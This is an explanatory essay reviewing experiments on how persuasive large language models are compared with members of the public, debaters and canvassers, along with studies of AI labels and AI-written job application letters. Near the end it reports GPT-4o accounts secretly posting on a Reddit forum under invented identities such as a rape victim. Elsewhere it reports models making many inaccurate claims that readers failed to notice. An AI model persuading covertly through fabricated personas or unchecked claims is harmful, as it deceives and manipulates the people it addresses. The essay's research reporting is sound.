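*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined early experiments on whether AI or humans are more persuasive. Of the 112 papers screened, seven compared the two directly and reported enough data to use. These contained 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants, and the pooled difference was g = 0.02 in favour of AI.

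Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. It allows comparison between experiments that use different rating scales. If people rated their support for the new pump from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, a g of 0.02 would mean that readers of the AI's memo averaged half a point higher than readers of the engineer's. The confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, which on this scale is from about one point in the engineer's favour to about two points in the AI's.

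The average looks like a draw, but the results behind it differ by more than chance would explain. Even if all twelve experiments had measured the same true difference, their results would vary because each used different people. A statistic called I² estimates how much of the spread goes beyond that chance variation. It is calculated as (Q − 11)/Q, where Q measures the spread and would be about 11 for twelve results if chance were the only cause. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which corresponds to a Q of about 46. About three quarters of the spread therefore needs another explanation, such as differences in the model, the topic or the form of the message.

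Their list of studies shows how differently the one-off messages and the dialogues came about:

| Form | Model | Comparisons | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off message | GPT-3 | 4 | 5,961 |
| One-off message | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1,008 |
| One-off message | GPT-4 | 2 | 734 |
| Dialogue | GPT-4 | 2 | 600 |
| Dialogue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 708 |
| Dialogue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 8,411 |

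More than three quarters of the participants in the one-off experiments were in tests of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The newest model in those experiments is GPT-4, from 2023, so we can't use the meta-analysis to judge how well a current model writes a persuasive memo.

The human-made messages varied just as much. Chu and Liu's study, the source of the two GPT-4 comparisons, tested the model against stories from earlier social science experiments. Chen and colleagues' study, which included nearly half of all 17,422 participants, used a campaign video as the human-made message. The two comparisons of vaccination messages, with 1,245 people, measured how effective readers thought the message was rather than whether it changed their minds.

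Hölbling and colleagues did look for a difference between the two forms. AI did slightly worse against humans in one-off messages than in dialogues, by 0.05, which chance could easily produce. When they allowed for the model and the topic at the same time, the gap grew to 0.49, but they warn that twelve results are too few for that calculation. It also makes GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. (Their comparison of forms counts eight one-off results and four dialogues, though their own list has seven and five.)

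### Against amateurs, students and professionals

Most tests of newer models modestly favour AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote at least 100 words giving their opinion of a political proposal, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph for the same person, based on their rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their finished paragraph. People could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they left it unchanged in 77% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%.

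In June 2026 the researchers gave a selection of these paragraphs to 7,996 new readers, who rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than paragraphs people wrote alone.

The AI version's lead came entirely from cases where it changed how the writer came across. Earlier readers had rated every paragraph for qualities such as clarity, confidence and informativeness, without knowing who wrote it. The AI version led by 2.87 points where it made a very different impression from the original, and was no more persuasive where the impression was much the same. Across the whole set, the AI changed the impression most when the human paragraph was weak. Writers who had seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points out of 100 in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained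 2.6.

Röttger and colleagues didn't sort the persuasion results by the writers' skill, but it seems likely that the AI mostly outperformed people who write poorly. If so, the results don't contradict the sceptics' claim, which is about skilled writers. A model could make an engineer's memos a few points more persuasive if the engineer writes badly, but could add little if they already write well.

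*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used somewhat better writers and small amounts of real money. American participants each saw six posts of up to 280 characters asking for donations to cancer charities, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first study, the human writers were 16 students with academic training in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 members of the public, who could win $10 if their posts were among the ten that raised the most.

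The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus, and the average student's post received 12.7%. When mostly the same AI posts were compared with posts by the public, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Among people who gave anything, AI posts received 52.7% of the donated money against students and 55.3% against the public. The AI's lead was about half as large against students, who had some relevant training, although different people judged the two sets of posts.

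All six posts competed for the same ten cents, so the experiment measures which post people favoured and can't show whether AI posts would raise more money in total. Caffier and colleagues also note that they did not test professional fundraisers.

AI is supposedly well suited to one-off messages because it can write a different version for every reader at almost no cost. Caffier and colleagues tested this by sorting participants into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity, and having both the model and human writers address posts to particular groups. Tailored posts raised no more than general ones in the first study and somewhat more in the second (13.7% of the bonus against 11.1%). But people rated an AI post meant for somebody very different as less persuasive than a general one (4.55 against 4.94 out of 7). Human posts showed no such drop, perhaps because the writers had tailored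 them less obviously.

The best-known test against professionals is an older study, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023). Ten content creators at the consulting firm Accenture wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer and campaign messages on subjects such as recycling and hand washing. Each text had to be under 100 words. The creators did this kind of work for clients, had a day for the task and knew that senior managers were interested in the study. GPT-4 wrote on the same subjects, and the researchers used its first answer every time.

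They also tried two ways of combining the writers. In one, the professional saw ChatGPT's text and could edit it or take ideas from it. In the other, ChatGPT received the professional's text and had the last word. Just over 1,200 people then rated the results, a third of them without any mention of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, these people's satisfaction with the texts averaged:

| Who wrote it | Satisfaction |
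|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 5.29 |
| ChatGPT, after seeing the professional's text | 5.23 |
| Professional, after seeing ChatGPT's text | 4.95 |
| Professional alone | 4.93 |

ChatGPT's text scored 5.29 unedited, and the professionals who started from it lowered the rating by about a third of a point with their changes. This is a problem for the idea that a model can draft while a person with taste makes the final judgement. However, the judges were lay readers, who also liked chatbot prose in Chakrabarty's experiment with the MFA writers. No experienced copywriter judged the texts, and one might have thought the changes improved them.

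The ratings are also only an indirect measure of persuasion. Zhang and Gosline asked people to imagine that they were the seller and rate their satisfaction with the text, then to rate their interest in the product or how far the campaign had convinced them. Their study included professional writers but did not measure whether anyone bought an air fryer or washed their hands. Caffier and colleagues measured behaviour, though without professional writers. In their first study, the correlation between how persuasive people found a post and how much they gave to it was only 0.34.

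The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites three studies for its conclusion that AI can write static text as convincing as that of human experts. If that is right, the sceptics are wrong about persuasion even where their case is strongest, though matching experts doesn't show that AI would persuade readers more often than they do.

A message from a capable model can also fail to persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave American readers texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether the United States should enlarge the Supreme Court. GPT-4's texts, which it had adapted to each reader's profile, moved opinion no more than neutral texts did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations). The 835 readers were split into five groups of about 167, so the study could have missed a small effect, and GPT-4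 was an old model by 2026. Still, the comparison with neutral texts is useful because an AI text can be as persuasive as a human one when neither persuades much.

### What a conversation adds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of a single message with a conversation. Its three experiments included nearly 77,000 British adults and covered 707 political issues. Most participants in the persuasion groups had a written conversation with an AI that tried to persuade them of a particular position. Some read a 200-word message by the same model and could not reply. The researchers compared both with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

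| Model | Message | Conversation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 9.0 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | 3.6 points |

In both cases the conversation was about one and a half times as effective as the message. The paper gives the GPT-4o advantage as 41%, but the figures in it work out to 48%. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that smaller recent studies had not found such a gap.

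A conversation might persuade better for several reasons, most obviously because the writer can reply to the reader. A person who writes a 200-word message has to guess what the reader will object to. If the head of operations is worried about cost and the memo spends its three paragraphs on reliability, most of the memo is wasted on her. In a conversation she would raise her worry, and the next reply could be about cost. If she said that the pump was serviced in the autumn, the AI could explain that a service doesn't replace a worn impeller.

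A conversation also has room for more facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told an AI to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or supplying evidence, and counted the checkable factual claims it made in each conversation. The strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion.

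Extra facts can't easily account for the whole advantage. At 0.30 points a claim, a gap of about three points would require a conversation to contain roughly ten more claims than the written message. The average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims, and a 200-word message has room for several. However, the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies with one another, so it may not carry over to messages.

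Conversations may persuade more than a single message partly because they take longer. They lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about one. A longer message might have closed some of the gap, or it might have bored people. Participants needed only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven. This suggests that being able to reply keeps people involved, although they had signed up for a study and knew they were in one. To separate the effect of replying from that of length, researchers could show some participants a transcript of someone else's conversation on the same issue. It would have the same number of words and facts but would answer another person's objections.

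The gap matters for the sceptics' claim because a poor result on the page doesn't imply a poor result in conversation, where AI beat champion debaters in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' 2026 contests. It also matters for office work, since few important decisions depend on a single memo that nobody discusses. The engineer can go to the head of operations and answer her questions, which a 200-word memo can't do, whoever wrote it.

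Even in the weaker form, a shift of six or seven points from one message that takes a minute to read is substantial, at least among people who have agreed to read it and on issues where their views can still change.

### Telling readers that AI wrote it

People enjoy a short story slightly less when it is labeled as AI-generated. This doesn't show whether a label also makes an argument less convincing, a question that matters to lawmakers because the European Union's AI Act and several American bills would require such labels.

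For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write one message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. A third were told that an expert AI model had written it, a third that a human policy expert had, and a third were told nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The study had no control group, so some of that rise might have happened without the message, but this would affect all three groups equally.

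Support rose 1.04 points less when the message was labeled as written by AI than when it was labeled as written by a human, and 0.11 points more than when it had no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The participants had noticed the labels, since 94.6% of those told that an AI wrote the message believed it. The labels also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

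The difference between the AI and human labels was not significant, but that does not rule out a moderate effect. Compared with the human label, the AI label could have reduced the average rise by as much as 2.9 points, nearly a third, or increased it by 0.8. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the gap widened to 1.8 points and narrowly missed significance, and older participants responded 3.1 points less to the AI label than to the human one. The comparison between the AI label and no label is more reassuring, and it is the relevant one for the proposed laws, which would label only AI text. Readers of unlabelled messages were already unsure who wrote them, with 39% assuming a human author and 31% an AI.

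Other experiments found bigger penalties, but they often measured something else. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another experiment, an AI label made an adviser seem less competent, but people thought the advice just as good and were just as willing to follow it. Abel and Johnson's readers likewise rated a story lower when it had an AI label but bid about as much for its ending. A label may mainly change what people think of the author, and have much less effect on their views of the subject.

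Zhang and Gosline found that when people were told a professional had written a text, their satisfaction with it rose by 0.09 points and they said they would pay roughly 20% more for it. Telling them that ChatGPT had written a text made no clear difference to either measure. When all the texts were labelled accurately, ChatGPT's still did at least as well as the professionals'.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest a reason why labeling a text as AI-generated might weaken an argument less than a story. They had told GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement, and a fact about student athletes is just as true if a machine reports it. A reader can also check that fact, or at least believe she could. A story about grief contains nothing to check, so her response depends more on who she thinks wrote it.

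Models also tend to appeal to logic, the style that a label should harm least. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) put Reddit questions on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It compared 7,657 of the models' replies with 372 of the most popular human replies. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the human ones. People more often appealed to fear, anger or other negative emotions, and spoke more from their own experience. The replies weren't written to win a debate, but the difference is much like the one Hölbling and colleagues noticed between human and AI messages in the experiments they reviewed.

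Gallegos and colleagues expect an AI label to reduce a message's persuasiveness more when the model has been prompted to sound warmer and more personal. They think labels and personal prose may rarely occur together, because people who must disclose that they used AI have little reason to make it sound human. That seems right for political campaigns but less so for offices, where people routinely use AI to write in their own names. If the head of operations trusts an engineer's calculations, learning that ChatGPT wrote them up should not change that. But a sentence about listening to the bearings in the pump house last January depends much more on the engineer having been there.

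## Conversations in which AI faced debaters and canvassers

For a while, researchers testing chatbots in conversation mostly compared them with members of the public. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 900 people in short debates against either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 and the human opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal details about the person it was debating was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

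The sceptics' claim is about skilled humans, though, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for people who would be hard to beat. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, released in June and since revised, reports four experiments in which AI or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The researchers publicly registered their plans before collecting the data.

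In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then paired them at random with an AI or a human, who tried by text to persuade them of the position. Participants could stop after two turns, and the website ended the conversation after ten. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then answered the same questions again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person.

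The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something that had nothing to do with politics.

The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All were told to argue with facts and evidence, the most effective of the eight strategies tested in the earlier British study of 77,000 people.

### The human persuaders

The baseline group was 132 people from Prolific who resembled the British population. They had no notice and no practice.

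A second group came from a tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of participants over three weeks and four elimination rounds. The researchers invited back about the best tenth. The idea came from forecasting research showing that people who predict events unusually well in one contest tend to do so again.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they had competed for nearly nine years on average. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted on which positions they could argue best, and the other human groups had to argue the same ones. The researchers also paid the debaters for an average of eight hours of research.

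The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who talked to strangers for a living to win support or donations. They had typically each held about 10,000 such conversations.

The four best persuaders in each of the three skilled groups won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 times the ratio of their effect to the AI's. Someone who moved opinion 60% as far as the AI earned a bonus of £9 per conversation.

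| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Notice | Practice conversations | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | none | none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days | about 13 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days | about 5 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days | none | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

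AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters and nearly three times as far as random members of the public. Its smallest lead was over the debaters, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points.

The paper also gives the AI's lead over the debaters as 6.0 points. This figure uses only the AI conversations from the first experiment, where the debaters took part and where AI had an effect of about 14 points. It is the cleaner comparison, since people were randomly assigned to a debater or an AI during the same weeks. The 4.6-point figure compares the debaters with the average AI conversation across all three experiments on opinions. It draws on more AI conversations, but they include later ones, partly with different models, that the debaters never competed against.

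### How much skill mattered

The debaters were only about a point more persuasive than the tournament winners, who had been ordinary Prolific workers a few weeks earlier. The tournament winners beat the random group by 2.5 points, but they had twice the pay, larger prizes and some practice, so it's hard to say how much of the gap was due to talent.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive each human in the first two experiments was. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received extra coaching, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments. Each debater held about 18 conversations, so a few easily persuaded listeners could inflate their result. To guard against this, the method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin. If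 every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results.

The analysis detected no individual differences in persuasiveness among the debaters. People this skilled may be about equally persuasive in a short text chat, but 18 conversations each would reveal only large differences. An employer trying to hire the most persuasive of several capable candidates would have much less evidence for choosing between them.

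AI led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was widest among people who had disagreed at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of opinion and 3.7 for someone three quarters of the way up, probably in part because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less).

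In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI conversations than the human ones, perhaps because the human partners were slow. This could have left an unrepresentative group in the human conversations, but only 4% to 5% of people dropped out overall, and AI stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited the debaters back to try the same. In two four-hour sessions, the 43 who came could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

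The debaters applied some of their coaching, writing about 19% more words per message and making about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a 54% increase. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Their effect after coaching, 9.7 points, was the largest by humans in the study but 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

The researchers also handicapped the AI for some participants in the second experiment, making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for 51 words. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

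Making a model wait is easy, but making it write to length is harder, since some models overshot and others undershot. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

new target = (51 − *p* × average length so far) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51 if its remaining replies averaged that length. In the end the replies averaged 55 words, almost the same as the debaters'.

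Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

Six replies from a debater total about 320 words and take nine or ten minutes to arrive, while six from the unrestricted AI total more than 1,700 words and arrive with almost no wait. Some of that gap comes from the experiment's rules. The website blocked pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so debaters had to retype any paragraphs they had prepared, and humans couldn't type while waiting for their partner's answer.

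The test changed message length and reply speed together, so it can't separate their effects. Length itself may persuade people, or people may lose interest when they wait a minute and a half for each reply.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry more information. They measured *claim density*, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. This would include "The pump is 22 years old" but not "we can't afford to wait." A program picked out the claims and checked them by searching the web.

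| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before a reply | Claims per conversation | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unrestricted | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | about 14 points |
| AI, human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 9.7 points |
| Debaters, coached | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 9.7 points |
| Debaters, first attempt | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 8.3 points |

(The debaters' claim counts are rough, worked out from the reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%.)

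The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect across 13 conditions, which included different groups of humans and versions of the AI. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did. The pattern also held among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

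Participants' ratings were consistent with this result. Slowing and shortening the AI's replies lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points each, out of 100. Ratings of how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. People also found the slower AI more human.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Judging by the difference between the two versions of the AI, the extra claims should have made it three or four points more persuasive. The debaters must have made up for this in some other way, perhaps by choosing better facts or fitting them more closely to what the other person had just written. There is a hint of this in the analysis that includes the slowed-down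 AI, where humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance.

It's also unclear how extra claims persuade. Suppose the engineer gives the head of operations ten facts about the pump. Each might persuade her a little, or nine might have no effect while the tenth, that the supplier closes for all of January, convinces her. She might also weigh none of them and assume that someone with ten facts must have a good case. The researchers acknowledge that the data fit all three explanations.

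In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher describes a separate study in which GPT-4 also wrote more than its human rivals, eight sentences to every two of theirs. It could recommend particular vegan brands, for example. The human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

Asking questions, often considered a major human strength in persuasion, helped surprisingly little in the larger study. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI's. But the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when they were short of facts.

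The experiments show that AI persuades better than champion debaters in a text chat, but they don't show that it writes better prose. It used fewer intensifying words than the humans did, and controlling for them didn't reduce its lead. When the researchers took away its advantage in speed and length, it was about as persuasive as the humans, who were trained in speaking and were typing against the clock. That is still good writing by most standards. Anyone who thinks AI prose is unpersuasive line by line would have expected the restricted AI to lose.

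AI's speed advantage should also matter less in a memo, because the engineer can spend all week on two pages and include every fact she has, and the head of operations won't see how long it took. This fits the evidence on one-off messages, where AI's lead over people is smaller and less consistent.

### True and false claims

If the number of claims matters so much, a persuader has an incentive to make them up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of all claims explained 89%. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones.

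Some of the models were more accurate than the humans and others were much less accurate. The earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggests why. Its fact-checking program rated 81% of the AI claims as accurate overall, but accuracy fell when the researchers pushed the models to supply more information. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. If the totals are taken as 25 and ten, a conversation would contain about 16 true and nine false claims in the first case and about eight true and two false in the second, so the listener would hear twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

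The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

Lying doesn't seem to make these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its effect on opinion fell slightly, though not significantly. This is a weak test, because the instruction hardly changed the model's accuracy. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so fast.

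None of these experiments gave participants a chance to find out that their persuader had been wrong and hold it against them later, as people can at work. A participant who hears that a policy would save £2 billion never has to act on the figure or meet the persuader again. A head of operations who is told that a new pump uses a third less electricity will find out whether it does, and she will remember who told her. A persuader who gets nine facts wrong in one conversation could win that argument but lose later ones.

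### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

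Filling a conversation with facts about an issue had been a poor way to get people to sign petitions, so this time the researchers told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave about 13 pence more.

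Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging a donation the researchers asked about. The largest gap was in helping people form a definite plan to give. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about their partner highly.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI won but thinks the paper overstates the result, because the donations were fractions of a pound. The firm's own record supports the objection. AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, so its canvassers normally ask people for much more than a pound of their own money. Participants in the study were giving away part of a bonus they had only just received, which is much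 easier, so the canvassers had no use for their skill at persuading people who are worried about their bills.

The canvassers also had to work by text. They had learned from 10,000 conversations, usually with people they could see or hear, and they had no practice conversations in the experiment.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their opinions once more. For most of them about ten months had passed.

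| | Just after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The humans' effect is indistinguishable from zero. The AI is still ahead of the humans by 1.5 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer, though they used different models and issues.

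The AI kept about 14% of its effect over time, and the humans kept about 5%. This is some evidence that people took in what the AI told them and weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The result also counts against the theory that the AI's long, quick replies overwhelmed people, so that they agreed without thinking the arguments through. That theory predicts shallow opinions and an effect that fades faster than the humans' did.

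The effect on donations didn't last in any measurable way. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the participants received another pound and could give some of it away. Those who had talked to Claude gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

How much fading matters depends on the decision. It makes no difference if the head of operations only has to sign the order for the pump on the afternoon of the conversation, but it matters a great deal if she also has to defend the purchase to the board ten months later.

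### Beyond a paid text chat

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than their debaters, and that the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. The conversations were also typed rather than spoken.

Speech would probably help the humans. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds that a debater took to type 54 words, she could have said about 240, nearly as many as the AI wrote. Tone, presence and standing might also matter more. But the researchers cite earlier findings that political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and that adding skilled, sympathetic listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. AI can also talk, but these experiments didn't test it in speech.

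Another doubt is that the listeners were paid to take part. The blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and points out that only 1.7% of voters responded when one American campaign sent them text messages from a chatbot.

Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversation, because most of the money went on advertisements that nobody could reply to. Many other things also affect an election, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements.

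Linch describes a rarer kind of evidence, from people who weren't paid to listen. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts using GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had placed GPT-4o's written arguments at only about the 78th percentile of the forum's users, so that test underestimated how the model would do here. But the Zurich accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which an honest persuader could not do. Visitors to the forum had also asked for an argument, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention.

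Linch guesses, with moderate uncertainty, that AI is currently somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what whole groups take for granted. The guess is based largely on how little effect AI seems to have had in the world so far. It is consistent with AI winning every contest that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held.

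Persuading colleagues is easier than persuading voters in that colleagues usually have to hear each other out, but harder in that they know each other's track records. A head of operations who has known an engineer for six years may remember that she was right about the boiler. Participants in these experiments knew nothing like that about the person or machine they were talking to.

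## Application letters after everyone could write a good one

Employers choosing among strangers have little track record to go on, and for a long time application letters helped. Economists call such a letter a *signal*, meaning something that is hard to produce and is therefore evidence of the producer's ability or effort. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973.

Suppose half the programmers who apply for a job are able and would do work worth $200 to the employer, and the other half are weak and would do work worth $100. An able programmer needs one hour to write a letter that discusses the details of the job. A weak one needs five, because she has to look up what half the details mean. If being seen as able is worth about three hours' work to either of them, the able one writes the letter and gains two hours. The weak one would lose two hours, so she sends a standard letter, and the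 employer can tell them apart.

Once able and less able programmers can both use a model to write a good application letter in a minute, both send one. The employer can't tell them apart by their letters, so it expects work worth the average, $150, from each applicant and won't pay more than that. An able programmer who won't work for less than $160 drops out, although she would have been worth hiring.

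The letter separated the able programmer from the weak one because it took the weak one more work to write, and the employer may have had no use for its contents. But extra work doesn't always separate people. If passing for able were worth six hours' work to the weak programmer, the weak programmer would write the letter too.

### What a tailored letter was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people around the world bid for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, posted from January 2021 to July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each application had a price and a short letter. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the letters averaged 89 words, and applicants applied about a minute and a half after opening the job post. In April 2023 the site gave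 many paying members a button that writes the letter for them.

Even a minute and a half of effort can be useful to an employer who has no better information. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin explains that employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

Galdin and Silbert measured how well each letter fitted its job by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details, understood the goal or proposed a plan. The other four concerned relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The researchers doubled the marks on the first five, added up all the marks and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. A letter nearly identical to another by the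 same worker got no marks on the first five, so someone who pasted the same flawless letter into every application would score about 5.1, almost exactly the average before ChatGPT.

One employer wanted an online shop where customers could design their own blankets. An applicant who spent 33 seconds listing the programming languages he knew scored 6.0. Another spent a little over two minutes, mentioned the blanket colours and photo uploads, and scored 14.8. After the writing tool arrived, an applicant used it to write a letter for a job on a car finance company's website and scored the same 14.8 in 31 seconds. In the letter, the applicant promised that the site would "not just be a beautiful design but a functional money-spinning asset." Another applicant for that job, who spent more than two minutes on a letter, apparently without the tool, scored 10.9.

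| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as one more point | about $9 | about $3 |
| Price cut that helped as much as a standard deviation more | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher chance of a five-star finish per extra point | 1.7 points | none |
| Higher chance of a five-star finish when time spent doubled | about 3.5 points | about 3.2 points |

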